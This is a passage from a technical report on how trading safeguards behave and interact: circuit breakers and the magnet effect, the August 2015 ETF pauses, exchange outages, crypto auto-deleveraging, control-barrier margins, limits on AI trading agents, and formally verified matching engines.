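This argument is weaker than it looks, because a magnet effect speeds up the approach to a threshold but doesn't determine what prices do afterwards. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their overnight limit. On March 16 the market was open for about one second before the halt. On those mornings people had little time to see prices nearing the threshold and rush to sell.

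March 18 is a better test, because the index fell for about two hours before the halt. In most groups of securities, the number of shares available at the best prices between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. was similar to January's. If traders had been rushing to get out before the halt, one would expect far fewer bids. WFE, the exchanges' industry association, also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts.

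The evidence on what happened after the halts is mixed. The Working Group found that quote volatility subsided quickly, that every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and that more stocks then paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts raised volatility and the gap between bids and offers just after reopening. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, as supporters of halts would hope.

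Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold in March 2020. He also said the market would probably have been fine without the halts. An orderly approach to the threshold can therefore be evidence against both the magnet effect and the need for a halt.

The two camps also rely on mostly the same few days. Between the introduction of price bands for single stocks and the Working Group's report, the S&P 500 fell at least 6 percent on only five days, all between March 9 and March 18, 2020. Any estimate of what happens in the last percentage point before a US halt therefore depends on those five days.

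### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has had many more halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls more than 8 percent from the previous close. According to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), the halt on November 6, three minutes after the market opened, was the tenth of the year. The count may be slightly off, since the newspaper called both the July 13 and July 28 halts the year's seventh. Another halt followed on July 29.

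The exchange also has a milder safeguard called a sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes after index futures have been down at least 5 percent for a minute. It triggered on November 23 for the second session in a row, with the KOSPI at 4,211, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On July 7, the index had stood at about 7,404 after falling 8 percent that day (CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026)). It had lost another 43 percent in four and a half months, despite the halts.

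Ten halts might mean that the threshold attracts prices, or that 2026 was an extraordinarily volatile year in which the rule worked as intended ten times. There is plenty of support for the second explanation. Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the KOSPI's daily high and low averaged 3.3 percent in the first six months, the second-highest figure for any first half. The exchange also switched single stocks to two-minute auctions a record 29,357 times.

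Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, because a tight threshold in a volatile market triggers the magnet effect too often. An 8 percent threshold is only about two and a half times the KOSPI's average daily range in early 2026. To test whether that was too tight, researchers could compare the minutes before each halt with equally steep falls that stopped short of 8 percent. They could also check whether selling speeds up after a sidecar, when traders know that the full halt is near.

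### Pauses in single stocks

Single-stock pauses are much more common than market-wide halts, so researchers have far more data on them. But pauses occur when prices are already moving violently, and volatility would usually fall from such a peak even without a pause. Lower volatility after a pause is therefore weak evidence by itself that the pause reduced it.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares pauses on Nasdaq with similar price moves in the same stocks before the rule existed. The 2017 version covers 1,513 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014. The possibility of a pause raised volatility and trading volume before the pause began, and both stayed higher for up to 30 minutes after it ended. The gap between bids and offers also widened. These results are roughly what the magnet effect predicts.

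But Hautsch and Horvath also found that some traders began to place orders against the price trend before the pause, and only when the rule was in force. They think the rule protects these traders, who would otherwise risk buying from someone better informed just before the price collapses. During the pause, the traders placed more such orders, and the prices implied by the order book gave useful information about where trading would settle. The prospect of a halt can therefore attract buyers as well as frighten others into selling.

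Guillaumie and colleagues at the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, examined halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues between April and December 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, but the gap between bids and offers was wider. They found no harm to the process by which prices absorb information.

The most favourable results come from Tokyo. Kasahara and Yamada studied the 500 most valuable listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021, about 873,000 combinations of stock and day, of which roughly 9 percent included a pause at the morning opening. The Tokyo exchange sets its limits in yen rather than percent, which happens to let researchers compare similar stocks that did and did not pause after the same percentage move. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for two similar companies, one with a share price of 1,000 yen and the other 1,500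 yen. If overnight news lowers both by 2.5 percent, the first falls 25 yen and opens normally, while the second falls 37.5 yen and pauses. Any later difference between them is then mostly due to the pause.

Using this variation, they found that pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between bids and offers, especially in less frequently traded stocks. The benefits came from traders who placed competitively priced orders against the initial move. On March 13, 2020, for example, orders for Toyota shares implied an opening price of 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m., but by the time trading began at 9:09 the price had risen to 5,926 yen. The benefits were smaller where people most want a safeguard to work, in volatile stocks that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling.

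Kasahara and Yamada criticize comparisons across periods, because high-frequency trading and other features of the market may have changed between them. Their own method avoids this problem, but every trader in their sample already knew about the pauses. It therefore estimates what happens when a pause occurs, not how the existence of the rule changed behaviour. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes that change. The two studies could both be right, because they measure different effects and because the rules differ. A Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, while the US pause lasts at least five minutes.

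Research on daily price limits, which restrict prices without necessarily stopping trade, is also unsettled. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes evidence of a magnet effect in Taiwan and South Korea, but also a study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to reverse near the limit.

### Why old data mislead the designer

A designer normally chooses a circuit breaker's threshold from past prices. Suppose an index has fallen at least 4 percent on six days a year, and at least 5 percent on two of those six. A circuit breaker at 5 percent should then trigger twice a year. But once the rule exists, traders start selling early whenever the index is down 4 percent. If this pushes the fall to 5 percent on half of the other four days, the circuit breaker triggers four times a year, twice as often as predicted.

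If the designer moved the threshold to 7 percent, neither set of records would be a reliable guide. Those from before the circuit breaker contain no rush to sell, and those from after it contain a rush near 5 percent that will probably move closer to 7. Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a circuit breaker can lead designers to severely underestimate how often it will trigger and choose a threshold that is too tight. China's regulators had never seen how their own investors would behave as losses neared a 5 percent threshold, because no such threshold had existed.

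In the notation used earlier for unmodeled dynamics, z includes the plans of other traders. If b is the threshold, those plans change according to

dz/dt = G(x, z, u, b)

A model fitted to data from one value of b reflects that value's effects, even if b does not appear in its equations. When the exchange changes b, the model can fail even though nothing else in the economy has changed. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

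A safety margin for model error does not completely solve the problem, because the designer has to estimate the size of the error from data too. If those data predate the rule, the margin may be too small near the threshold, where the rule changes behaviour most.

A trading firm's own safety filter can also change the behaviour it is meant to limit. Suppose the filter checks the portfolio every minute and allows for a fall of 1 percent before the next check. If the market halts for 15 minutes and reopens 4 percent lower, the firm cannot sell during the halt and its loss may exceed the limit. The firm could avoid this by selling whenever a halt looks likely. That may protect one firm, but if many firms install the same rule, their combined selling pushes the price to the threshold that triggers the halt.

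Some proposals try to weaken this feedback. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that triggering halts by volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect. Exchanges could also keep their thresholds secret, but Guillaumie and colleagues point out that predictable halts help traders prepare to supply liquidity. The researchers found no clear evidence on whether disclosing thresholds does more good or harm.

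Behaviour can also change while the rule stays the same. In March 2020, stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The MWCB Working Group thought this was partly because that day's decline had been gradual and all stocks were already trading, and partly because traders had learned from the three halts in the previous ten days.

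## What happens when safeguards in linked markets interact, or run on bad data?

The first market-wide sell-off under the price bands for single US stocks came on August 24, 2015. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a review by the NYSE, reports that exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 times on a typical day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds. The SEC's staff counted 1,058 pauses in 327 such products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

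The news that morning was bad but not catastrophic. Asian share prices had dropped overnight, and E-mini futures had hit their 5 percent limit before the stock market opened. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 a.m. and was back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from the SEC staff's research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Other funds did much worse, with some trading more than 40 percent away from the value of their holdings, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017).

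### A fund with half its holdings halted

Suppose a fund share represents one share each of four companies, A, B, C and D. Each closed at $25, so the fund share was worth $100. The next morning C and D trade at $22.50, while A and B are halted. The last known prices add up to $95, but the prices for A and B are from the day before. The fund share is worth $90 if A and B reopen 10 percent lower, and $75 if they reopen 40 percent lower.

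Now a wave of sell orders pushes the fund down to $80. On a normal day, an arbitrageur would buy the fund, sell all four stocks and lock in the difference. With A and B halted, the arbitrageur can sell only C and D, and must bear the risk that A and B reopen lower. An arbitrageur unwilling to risk a loss even in the 40 percent case will bid no more than $75. If A and B then reopen at $22.50, everyone who sold at $75 will have received a sixth less than their fund shares were worth.

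The fund has its own price bands, so trading in it soon pauses too. Traders who were using the fund to hedge or to value C and D lose that price as well, so they have a reason to bid less for those stocks.

Something like this happened on August 24. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 stocks listed there, because its partly manual openings take longer on volatile days. The rest could still trade on other exchanges, so they still had prices, but less reliable ones than usual.

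Other safeguards kept arbitrageurs away too. After a stock has fallen 10 percent, a US rule generally lets short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, trade only above the best bid. This restriction took effect in more than 2,000 securities, making it harder to buy a fund while selling the stocks it held. Market makers told the NYSE that they had wanted to buy more, but their pre-trade controls blocked further orders until someone manually overrode the limit. Some were also discouraged from buying by the fear that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought, unlike in the magnet effect, where the expectation of a halt makes traders hurry to sell.

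Wilson and colleagues add that automatic fail-safes probably shut down some market-making programs, as happened in 2010. A program built to profit from gaps of a few hundredths of a percent between a fund's price and the value of its holdings may treat a gap ten times larger as a data error, but many of the strange prices on August 24 were real.

### Two pauses down, four pauses up

More than 60 percent of the day's pauses came when prices were rising too fast. At the time, the price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as later in the morning. As one market maker told the NYSE, this let prices fall quickly at the open but made them recover slowly from 9:45.

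Take a fund that opens at $100 with a 10 percent band. Suppose that each time it reaches a band it pauses for five minutes and reopens at the band's price. It falls to $90, pauses, falls to $81 and pauses again. At 9:45 the band narrows to 5 percent, and buyers decide that the fund is worth $100 after all. The price now has to go

81 → 85.05 → 89.30 → 93.77 → 98.46

with a pause at each of the four steps after $81. The recovery takes at least 20 minutes, though nobody disagrees about the value any more.

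Prices can in principle move further than this in a reopening auction, but NYSE Arca, where most of the funds were listed, used collars to limit the auction price. If the auction left many buy orders unfilled, the next pause could follow almost immediately. On that exchange, 79 funds and similar products paused at least five times each. Across the market, fifty pauses came at 9:45, when the bands narrowed and excluded prices they had allowed a moment earlier.

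The bands also failed for short periods after trading pauses, because exchanges could resume trading before the central processor had sent them new bands. During these gaps, which usually lasted milliseconds, 4,059 trades took place outside the bands that should have applied.

### How much of the damage came from the halts?

Trading halts cannot explain every price gap between a fund and its holdings. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although every stock it held had opened at 9:30.

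The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), prepared by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, compares three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and Vanguard's VOO stayed fairly close to the E-mini, while iShares' IVV paused twice and moved away from it. Between the pauses, the gap between bids and offers for IVV grew to more than 250 times its average. The three funds hold essentially the same shares, so missing prices for those shares should have hurt all three alike. IVV's problem therefore started in the trading of IVV itself, and the pauses may have made it worse.

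*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) looked for the features that separated funds that paused from funds that did not. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same ratio was five for drops in liquidity and 21 for correlation with the S&P 500. The correlation result fits two explanations. Funds that follow the US market hold the stocks that were halted or late to open, but they are also what investors sell when they want to get out of US shares quickly. A model with four variables perfectly sorted 20 similar funds into those that paused and those that did not, but four variables can often sort 20 cases after the fact.

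About 78 percent of the funds that paused in Gerig and Murphy's sample did so for the first time before 9:45. The most likely sequence is that a flood of sell orders hit thin order books, the price bands triggered pauses as designed, and the pauses made it harder for prices to recover.

### An index made of old prices

On August 24, the value of SPY's holdings fell as much as 8 percent below Friday's close, past the market-wide circuit breaker's first threshold of 7 percent. The breaker did not trigger because the rule uses the published S&P 500 index, which fell only 5.2 percent.

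The index provider generally uses the last price from the exchange where each stock is listed. Until the NYSE opened a stock, the index used that stock's closing price from Friday. In the four-company example, this is why $95 appears when the true value is $90. The delayed openings, a safeguard against disorderly prices, kept part of the fall out of the index that another safeguard relied on.

Nobody can say whether a halt would have helped. It would have stopped trading in the stocks and the funds together, but SPY was already recovering by 9:40, and a 15-minute halt might only have delayed the recovery. Still, the guarantee that trading stops if the market falls 7 percent was false that morning, because the halt depended on a particular calculation showing that fall.

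### Rules for reopening

The exchanges changed several rules afterwards. When a stock has no opening trade, its first reference price now comes from the previous day's close, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* explains. The old method used the midpoint between the best bid and offer on the listing exchange. If the only quotes in a rarely traded fund were a bid of $10 and an offer of $50, the reference price was $30, even if the fund had closed at $20. The change could remove 80 to 90 percent of spurious pauses, according to an analysis cited in the NYSE's review.

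Such pauses were common on ordinary days too. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that an outsized share of pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading and in the five minutes after the bands narrowed. Prices tended to return to the old bands after a pause, which suggests that many pauses reflected a brief shortage of orders rather than a change in value. The current plan no longer doubles the bands in the morning.

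The biggest change was to reopenings. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a stock ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened it. Under an amendment the SEC approved in January 2017, everyone has to wait for the listing exchange, and nobody may trade without price bands. One aim was to reduce repeat pauses, according to the order in the Federal Register (2017). NYSE Arca also began widening its auction collars in the direction of the excess orders, so that one auction could move the price far enough to satisfy them.

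These changes made the exchanges act together, but they also made every exchange depend more on the listing exchange's systems and the processor's calculations. The plan's fallback price for technical faults works only if somebody notices the fault.

### The 2,824 auctions that never happened

On January 24, 2023, the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and its staff did not find out for 39 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the failure to a backup trading system that should have been off. The NYSE settled without admitting or denying the findings.

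Staff had started the backup the evening before for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. An automatic check flagged a problem at about 11 p.m. The staff assumed unfinished maintenance was the only cause and manually marked the check as passed.

At 1:01 a.m. the central processor began to accept connections. For 2,824 securities, the backup connected before the main system and sent leftover quotes with a price and quantity of zero. The processor published them, and another NYSE system read the data and marked each security as already quoted that day. The exchange normally sends no quote before its auction, so the main trading system used this mark to check whether an auction had taken place.

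The staff found both systems running at 1:48 a.m., shut down the backup and restarted the main one. The restart erased the false marks, but the main system then collected them again from the system that had stored them. By about 3:33 a.m. the staff believed they had fixed everything.

At 9:30 the main system therefore skipped the auctions. It cancelled auction-only orders and matched the rest. The first trade in each security became the reference price for its bands, and in 84 cases that trade's price was far from prices elsewhere in the market.

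Suppose a stock is worth $100, but the first trade is a stray one at $80. A 5 percent band around that price runs from $76 to $84, so any trade within it is at least $16 too low. Buyers willing to pay about $100 can bid no more than $84, and hardly anyone will sell at that price. Their bids pile up at the upper band, and trading pauses after 15 seconds.

The NYSE's staff checked the 84 pauses and confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger them. This check could not show whether the bands were in the right place. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational. It discovered the missing auctions at 10:09 and still did not know at 10:53 how many securities were affected.

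Exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades. The NYSE paid member firms over $5.77 million for their losses, and the SEC fined it $9 million. The NYSE now keeps its own record of which auctions it has held and monitors the auctions directly. Before, it monitored only whether each security was open.

### Faulty bands and a $185 share of Berkshire Hathaway

On June 3, 2024, the processor itself published wrong price bands. The Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees the processor, said in a statement quoted by The Stack (2024) that the problem lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and "may have been related to a new software release". It fixed the problem by switching to a second data center that still ran the older version. The faulty bands triggered pauses in up to 40 securities, according to an NYSE statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others*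 (2024).

One of them was Berkshire Hathaway's Class A stock. At about 9:50, its price dropped from roughly $622,000 to $185 within seconds, according to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). Even a 10 percent band around $622,000 would have had a floor near $560,000. The NYSE later cancelled all erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024).

The official statements establish that the bands were wrong, but they do not explain the trades. The trader Joe Saluzzi, in a post that Markets Media (2024) reproduced, objected that a sale should have used up every better bid first. He has a point, because a faulty band can allow a sale at too low a price but does not remove the higher bids. Something else must have emptied the order book or kept orders from reaching it.

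### Closing winning positions to keep an exchange solvent

Crypto exchanges use a different kind of safeguard, which protects their own solvency. Traders can bet on a coin's price with a small deposit. When losses have nearly used up the deposit, the exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the bet. If the price has moved too far for the deposit to cover the loss, an insurance fund pays the rest. If the fund runs out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes bets on the winning side.

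Suppose Ann bets on a rise in 10 coins at $100 each with a deposit of $100. Her losses would use up the deposit at $90, but the price drops straight to $85, where she has lost $150. That is $50 more than her deposit, and the exchange's insurance fund has only $20 to cover it. To avoid owing more than it can pay, the exchange picks Ben, who bet on a fall in 10 coins, also at $100 each, and closes both positions at $90. Ben receives $10 a coin instead of the $15 he would have earned at the current price, so he gives up $50 of profit.

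But Ben also owned 10 real coins on another exchange, and his bet was a hedge against a fall in their price. With the hedge gone, he loses another $150 if the price drops to $70. To avoid that, he has to sell the coins at once. The sale pushes down the price on the second exchange and may set off liquidations there, leaving the wider market worse off even though the first exchange kept exactly to its limit.

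Exchanges used this mechanism on October 10, 2025, when coin prices collapsed after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion in positions liquidated within 24 hours, held by some 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably much higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation a second. These totals measure the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. Ann's position would count as roughly $1,000, although she lost $100.

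Bad data also played a part. A token called USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had deposited it as collateral lost positions because Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation, but maintained that the token fell after the market had reached its lowest point and so had not caused the crash.

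### Does coordination help?

In the example of the four companies, the trouble came from trading the fund while half its holdings were halted. If the fund and all four stocks had stopped and reopened together, arbitrageurs could have priced and hedged the whole basket. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, made a similar case in *Traders, Start Your Engines*, arguing that the pauses of August 24 had worked but that the exchanges' different reopening methods added confusion. Its members had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the design of their funds, but the NYSE's own review also recommended common procedures.

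The four market-wide halts of March 2020 offer some support. Trading in all US stocks stopped together and resumed in a much more orderly way than on August 24, when some funds paused repeatedly. But the comparison is loose because the exchanges had since changed the bands, the auctions and the reference prices, and any of these changes could account for the difference.

Stopping linked markets together can also close one that is working. When IVV paused in 2015, its options had to stop trading too. Yet whenever those options were trading, their bid-ask spreads were about as wide as those of options on SPY and VOO, even while IVV's own market was in disarray. Options traders could presumably use the E-mini and the other two funds as a guide. Cornerstone Research therefore suggested studying whether a fund's options should keep trading while the fund is paused if other funds on the same index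 remain open.

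## Which guarantees would have survived these episodes, and why?

A guarantee can survive an imperfect model if the designer leaves enough margin for the model's errors, and control theorists have proved how much is enough for several kinds of error. In the episodes above, guarantees about prices or losses would have needed a very large margin, because other traders can move the price at any time. A limit on a trader's own position needs very little margin, provided that the software checks every order and counts the position correctly.

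### How much error a barrier condition can absorb

Take a system with a single number x that must not fall below zero. The designer's model is dx/dt = u, where u is the action, but the real system moves according to

dx/dt = u − z

where z is a constant push that the model leaves out. The safety filter uses h = x and α = 1, so it permits only actions with u ≥ −x. Suppose the controller always takes the lowest permitted action, u = −x. Without the push, x shrinks toward zero and never crosses it. With z = 0.2, the equation becomes

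dx/dt = −x − 0.2

and x falls toward −0.2. If it starts at 1, it crosses zero after about 1.8 units of time.

The state x goes no lower than −0.2 because the filter keeps working outside the safe set. At x = −0.2, the filter requires an action of at least 0.2, which cancels the push. Wherever h is negative, the barrier condition forces h to rise, so the controller steers back toward the safe set. This is why the system settles within the larger set that Xu and colleagues found for bounded disturbances. That set grows with the disturbance, but the original safe set remains invariant if the disturbance shrinks to zero at its edge and is small enough just outside it. With z = x/2, for example, dx/dt is −1.5x and x never crosses zero.

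A designer who knows that z never exceeds 0.2 can add a margin and require u ≥ −x + 0.2, which keeps x at or above zero. But if z reaches 0.5, x can sink to −0.3. The designer could also choose a larger α. With α = 10 and no margin, a push of 0.2 takes x only to −0.02. However, the filter then lets the system approach the edge faster and has to correct it more sharply, which is risky if actions take effect late.

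### Errors that depend on the action

To handle a delay, Seiler and colleagues write w for the difference between the command that takes effect and the one the controller is sending now. They do not assume a fixed limit on w, since a sudden change of command can make it large. Instead, they compare it with a signal v, which a known formula calculates from the commands so far. They assume that for every time T

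∫₀ᵀ e^(αt) · (v² − w²) dt ≥ 0

so that w may exceed v at some moments but not in this weighted total. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α · h + λ · (v² − w²)

for every possible w, where λ is a positive constant. Multiplying both sides by e^(αt) and adding up over time makes the last term at least zero, so h(T) is at least h(0) · e^(−αT). This is the same guarantee as without the delay. In the simulation with a delay of 0.13 seconds, the point mass now takes a wider path and misses the obstacle.

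The method needs an exact measurement of the state x, and sometimes no action satisfies the stricter condition. A smaller λ tends to make a permitted action easier to find, but it also leads to wider detours.

Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, study actions that take effect immediately but too weakly or too strongly. A trader that must sell 1,000 shares, and knows that at least half of any order will execute, can order the sale of 2,000, if it has that many. If it can count on only a tenth, it must order 10,000. The theorem requires this fraction to be above zero, so it does not cover a trading halt, when no order is large enough because nothing executes.

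A controller may also be too weak to correct a large error in time. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this by giving the system a backup plan. At every step, the filter simulates the plan and checks that it would bring the system to a safe place with room to spare. If the disturbance never exceeds ξ, the real path differs from the simulated one after time τ by at most

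(ξ / L) · (e^(Lτ) − 1)

where L limits how quickly small differences can grow. With ξ = 0.1 and L = 1, this is 0.17 after one unit of time and 14.7 after five. A backup plan that takes five times as long can therefore need about 86 times the margin. The bound is tighter if the plan draws nearby paths together, as it does in the paper's example of a rotating spacecraft. For a trader, the obvious backup plan is to sell everything, and a large sale can push the price further away from where the simulation put it. The theorem also assumes that the plan can hold the system in its safe place under every disturbance up to ξ.

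### Where markets break the assumptions

A useful bound on the error in a market is very hard to find. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes, so a bound that held that day would have had to allow for a fall of nearly 100 percent. Price bands don't give a tighter bound, because reopening auctions are exempt and a band doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy at its lower limit.

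The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. Knight's router had the wrong count of shares bought, and on August 24, 2015, the market-wide circuit breaker relied on an index that still contained Friday's prices. A margin can cover a measurement error if the error is bounded. Knight's error kept growing because each unwanted trade added to it. At the average pace of Knight's trading that morning, the unwanted positions would have used up a margin of $100 million in about 40 seconds.

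Other traders may also respond to the safeguard. Return to the equation dx/dt = u − z, and suppose the designer adds a margin m, so that the filter requires u ≥ −x + m. In a market, a larger margin might mean selling earlier, which leads others to sell too. Let the push therefore grow with the margin:

z = 0.2 + k · m

At the edge of the safe set, the filter prevents a further fall only if m is at least 0.2 + k · m, which means

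m ≥ 0.2 / (1 − k)

A margin of 0.2 is enough if k is 0, but the designer needs 0.4 if k is 0.5 and 2 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, no margin works, because the push grows at least as fast as the margin. Nobody knows k for a real market in advance, and it is probably highest when many firms use similar rules, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

The most favourable theorem, in which the disturbance disappears at the edge of the safe set, describes roughly the opposite of the magnet effect.

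A filter also needs an action the firm can carry out. A firm can always stop buying, but it can't sell during a halt, after its kill switch has triggered, or when nobody is bidding.

### A position limit and a loss limit on one agent

Suppose an AI trading agent may hold at most 1,000 shares. Let q be the number it holds and B the number in its open buy orders. A pre-trade control accepts a new buy order only if

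q + B + new order ≤ 1,000

If the agent holds 600 shares and has open buy orders for 300, the 1,000-share limit lets it order up to 100 more. When a buy order executes, shares move from open orders (B) to holdings (q), and the sum stays the same. When the agent sells shares or an exchange cancels one of its buy orders, the sum falls. Only a new buy order can raise the sum, and the control checks every new buy order. The agent therefore never holds more than 1,000 shares, however the price moves or other traders react.

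The control has to count open orders for this to work. If it counted only the 600 shares the agent already holds, it would accept an order for 400 and then another for 400 before the first executed, and the agent could end up with 1,400 shares.

Counting open orders also keeps the limit effective when reports are late or missing. An order stays in B until the control receives a report of its outcome, so if reports stop arriving, the control soon blocks new orders. A check of this kind on the orders leaving Knight's router could have stopped the router despite the broken counter.

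The guarantee still has conditions. The control must keep counting an order until the exchange confirms its cancellation, because the order may execute in the meantime. Every order must go through the control, and at Citigroup some did not. Only the agent's own trades may change its holding. If an exchange cancels a completed sale, as happened after the flash crash, the shares return to the agent and could take its holding above 1,000. A firm and its exchanges can check these conditions by inspecting records and procedures, without forecasting the market.

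If the agent also has a loss limit of $5,000 and bought 1,000 shares at $100, it has to sell before the price falls below $95. At $96 it has lost $4,000, which leaves h at $1,000. If trading stops and then reopens at $80, the loss is $20,000. The agent couldn't have sold during the halt, whatever the value of γ.

It could only have protected itself by holding fewer shares beforehand. If the price can fall by at most J dollars before the agent is able to sell, the agent is safe when

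q · J ≤ h

With $1,000 left under the limit, the agent can hold 500 shares if J is $2, but only 62 if J is $16. A share's price cannot fall below zero, so at $96 a share the agent can safely hold ten shares whatever happens. A loss limit can therefore be almost as reliable as a position limit, but only for an agent that can afford to lose everything it has invested. An agent that sells borrowed shares doesn't have this option, because a share's price has no upper bound.

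The position limit is more reliable, but like a broker's exposure threshold, it does not cap losses.

### Twenty agents with sound certificates

A loss limit can also fail without an external price jump. Suppose an agent holds 100,000 shares at $50, and each share sold lowers the price by $0.00001. Selling everything lowers the price by $1, so the agent receives an average of $0.50 per share less than the starting price, and getting out costs it about $50,000. If its certificate allows a cost of $100,000, the agent appears to have a safety factor of two.

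Now suppose that several identical agents sell at the same time. If there are N agents with Q shares each, and each share sold lowers the price by c, then the cost to each agent is

c · N · Q² / 2

| Agents selling | Fall in the price | Cost to each agent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $5 | $250,000 | $1.25 million |
| 20 | $20 | $1 million | $20 million |

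If 20 agents sell at once, each loses ten times its certified limit. If they sell one after another, the first loses $50,000 and the last loses $1.95 million, so each agent has a reason to sell before the others.

All 20 certificates are correct. Each one guarantees that exiting a position costs at most $100,000 if the other agents are not selling. But the agents are identical, so news that makes one of them sell will probably make them all sell. Testing a single agent alone, however carefully, won't reveal this problem.

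An agent that sells alone can hold about 141,000 shares and stay within the $100,000 limit. If all 20 might sell together, each can hold only about 31,600. That figure depends on the number of agents. If a 21st agent of the same size joins, the cost to each rises to about $105,000, and the original 20 may not know it exists.

Real prices don't fall in a straight line. The loss would be smaller if buyers arrived when the shares looked cheap, or larger if bids disappeared as they did in 2010. The example also assumes that all the agents want to sell at once. A market with more varied strategies would be safer, but an agent's certificate cannot establish how varied the other agents' strategies are.

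### What computers have checked about trading venues

Some guarantees about markets don't require a forecast of what traders will do. A venue's matching rules determine which buy orders trade with which sell orders, and researchers can prove that a matching program follows these rules for every possible list of orders.

*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) describes trading software as a stack, with venues at the bottom, order routers above them and trading algorithms above those. Passmore and Denis Ignatovich argued in 2017 that a flaw in a venue's matching rules undermines everything higher in the stack. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020) addressed this problem with Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

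Sarswat and Singh proved that a standard method for opening auctions is fair, in that it never fills a lower bid while leaving a higher one unfilled. They also proved that no other method with a single price for everyone can produce more trades. Separate prices sometimes can. Suppose two buyers will pay up to $10 and $6, and two sellers want at least $8 and $5. With separate prices, the $10 buyer can trade with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $5 seller. No single price suits all four, so an auction with one price produces only one trade. The proofs are limited to orders for one share each and do not cover continuous trading.

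Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, extended this work to continuous trading. They proved that three rules completely determine which orders trade:

- Orders left in the book cannot trade with one another.
- Orders with better prices trade first, and at the same price, earlier orders do.
- The system does not lose, invent or alter orders.

Because only one result is correct, a regulator can run the verified program on an exchange's order records and compare its trades with the real ones. Garg and Sarswat did this for two stocks, processing about 31,000 instructions in total in less than a second. The first stock had no mismatch. In the second stock's records, an instruction to delete an order appeared before the order itself. They later published a faster version in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024).

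In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) extended the auction proofs to orders of any size and checked one day's auctions in an exchange's 100 largest stocks. The program flagged three, and in each case the exchange had left a market order to sell unfilled. The researchers suspect that the exchange's own system had generated an entry in the order records under a rule they didn't know about. A mismatch therefore proves that the trades, the records and the stated rules are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

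Stated rules can also contradict themselves. In 2015 the bank UBS paid $14 million to settle an SEC case about its dark pool, a private venue that does not display its orders. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, turned the pool's public description into a model of about 800 lines and found that the pool's ranking of orders could be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The following example uses simpler numbers than theirs and has three orders to buy at the same price. A conditional order is an invitation to trade that the sender still has to confirm.

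| Order | Type | Arrival | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 10:00:02 | 400 |
| B | Conditional | 10:00:03 | 500 |
| C | Conditional | 10:00:01 | 300 |

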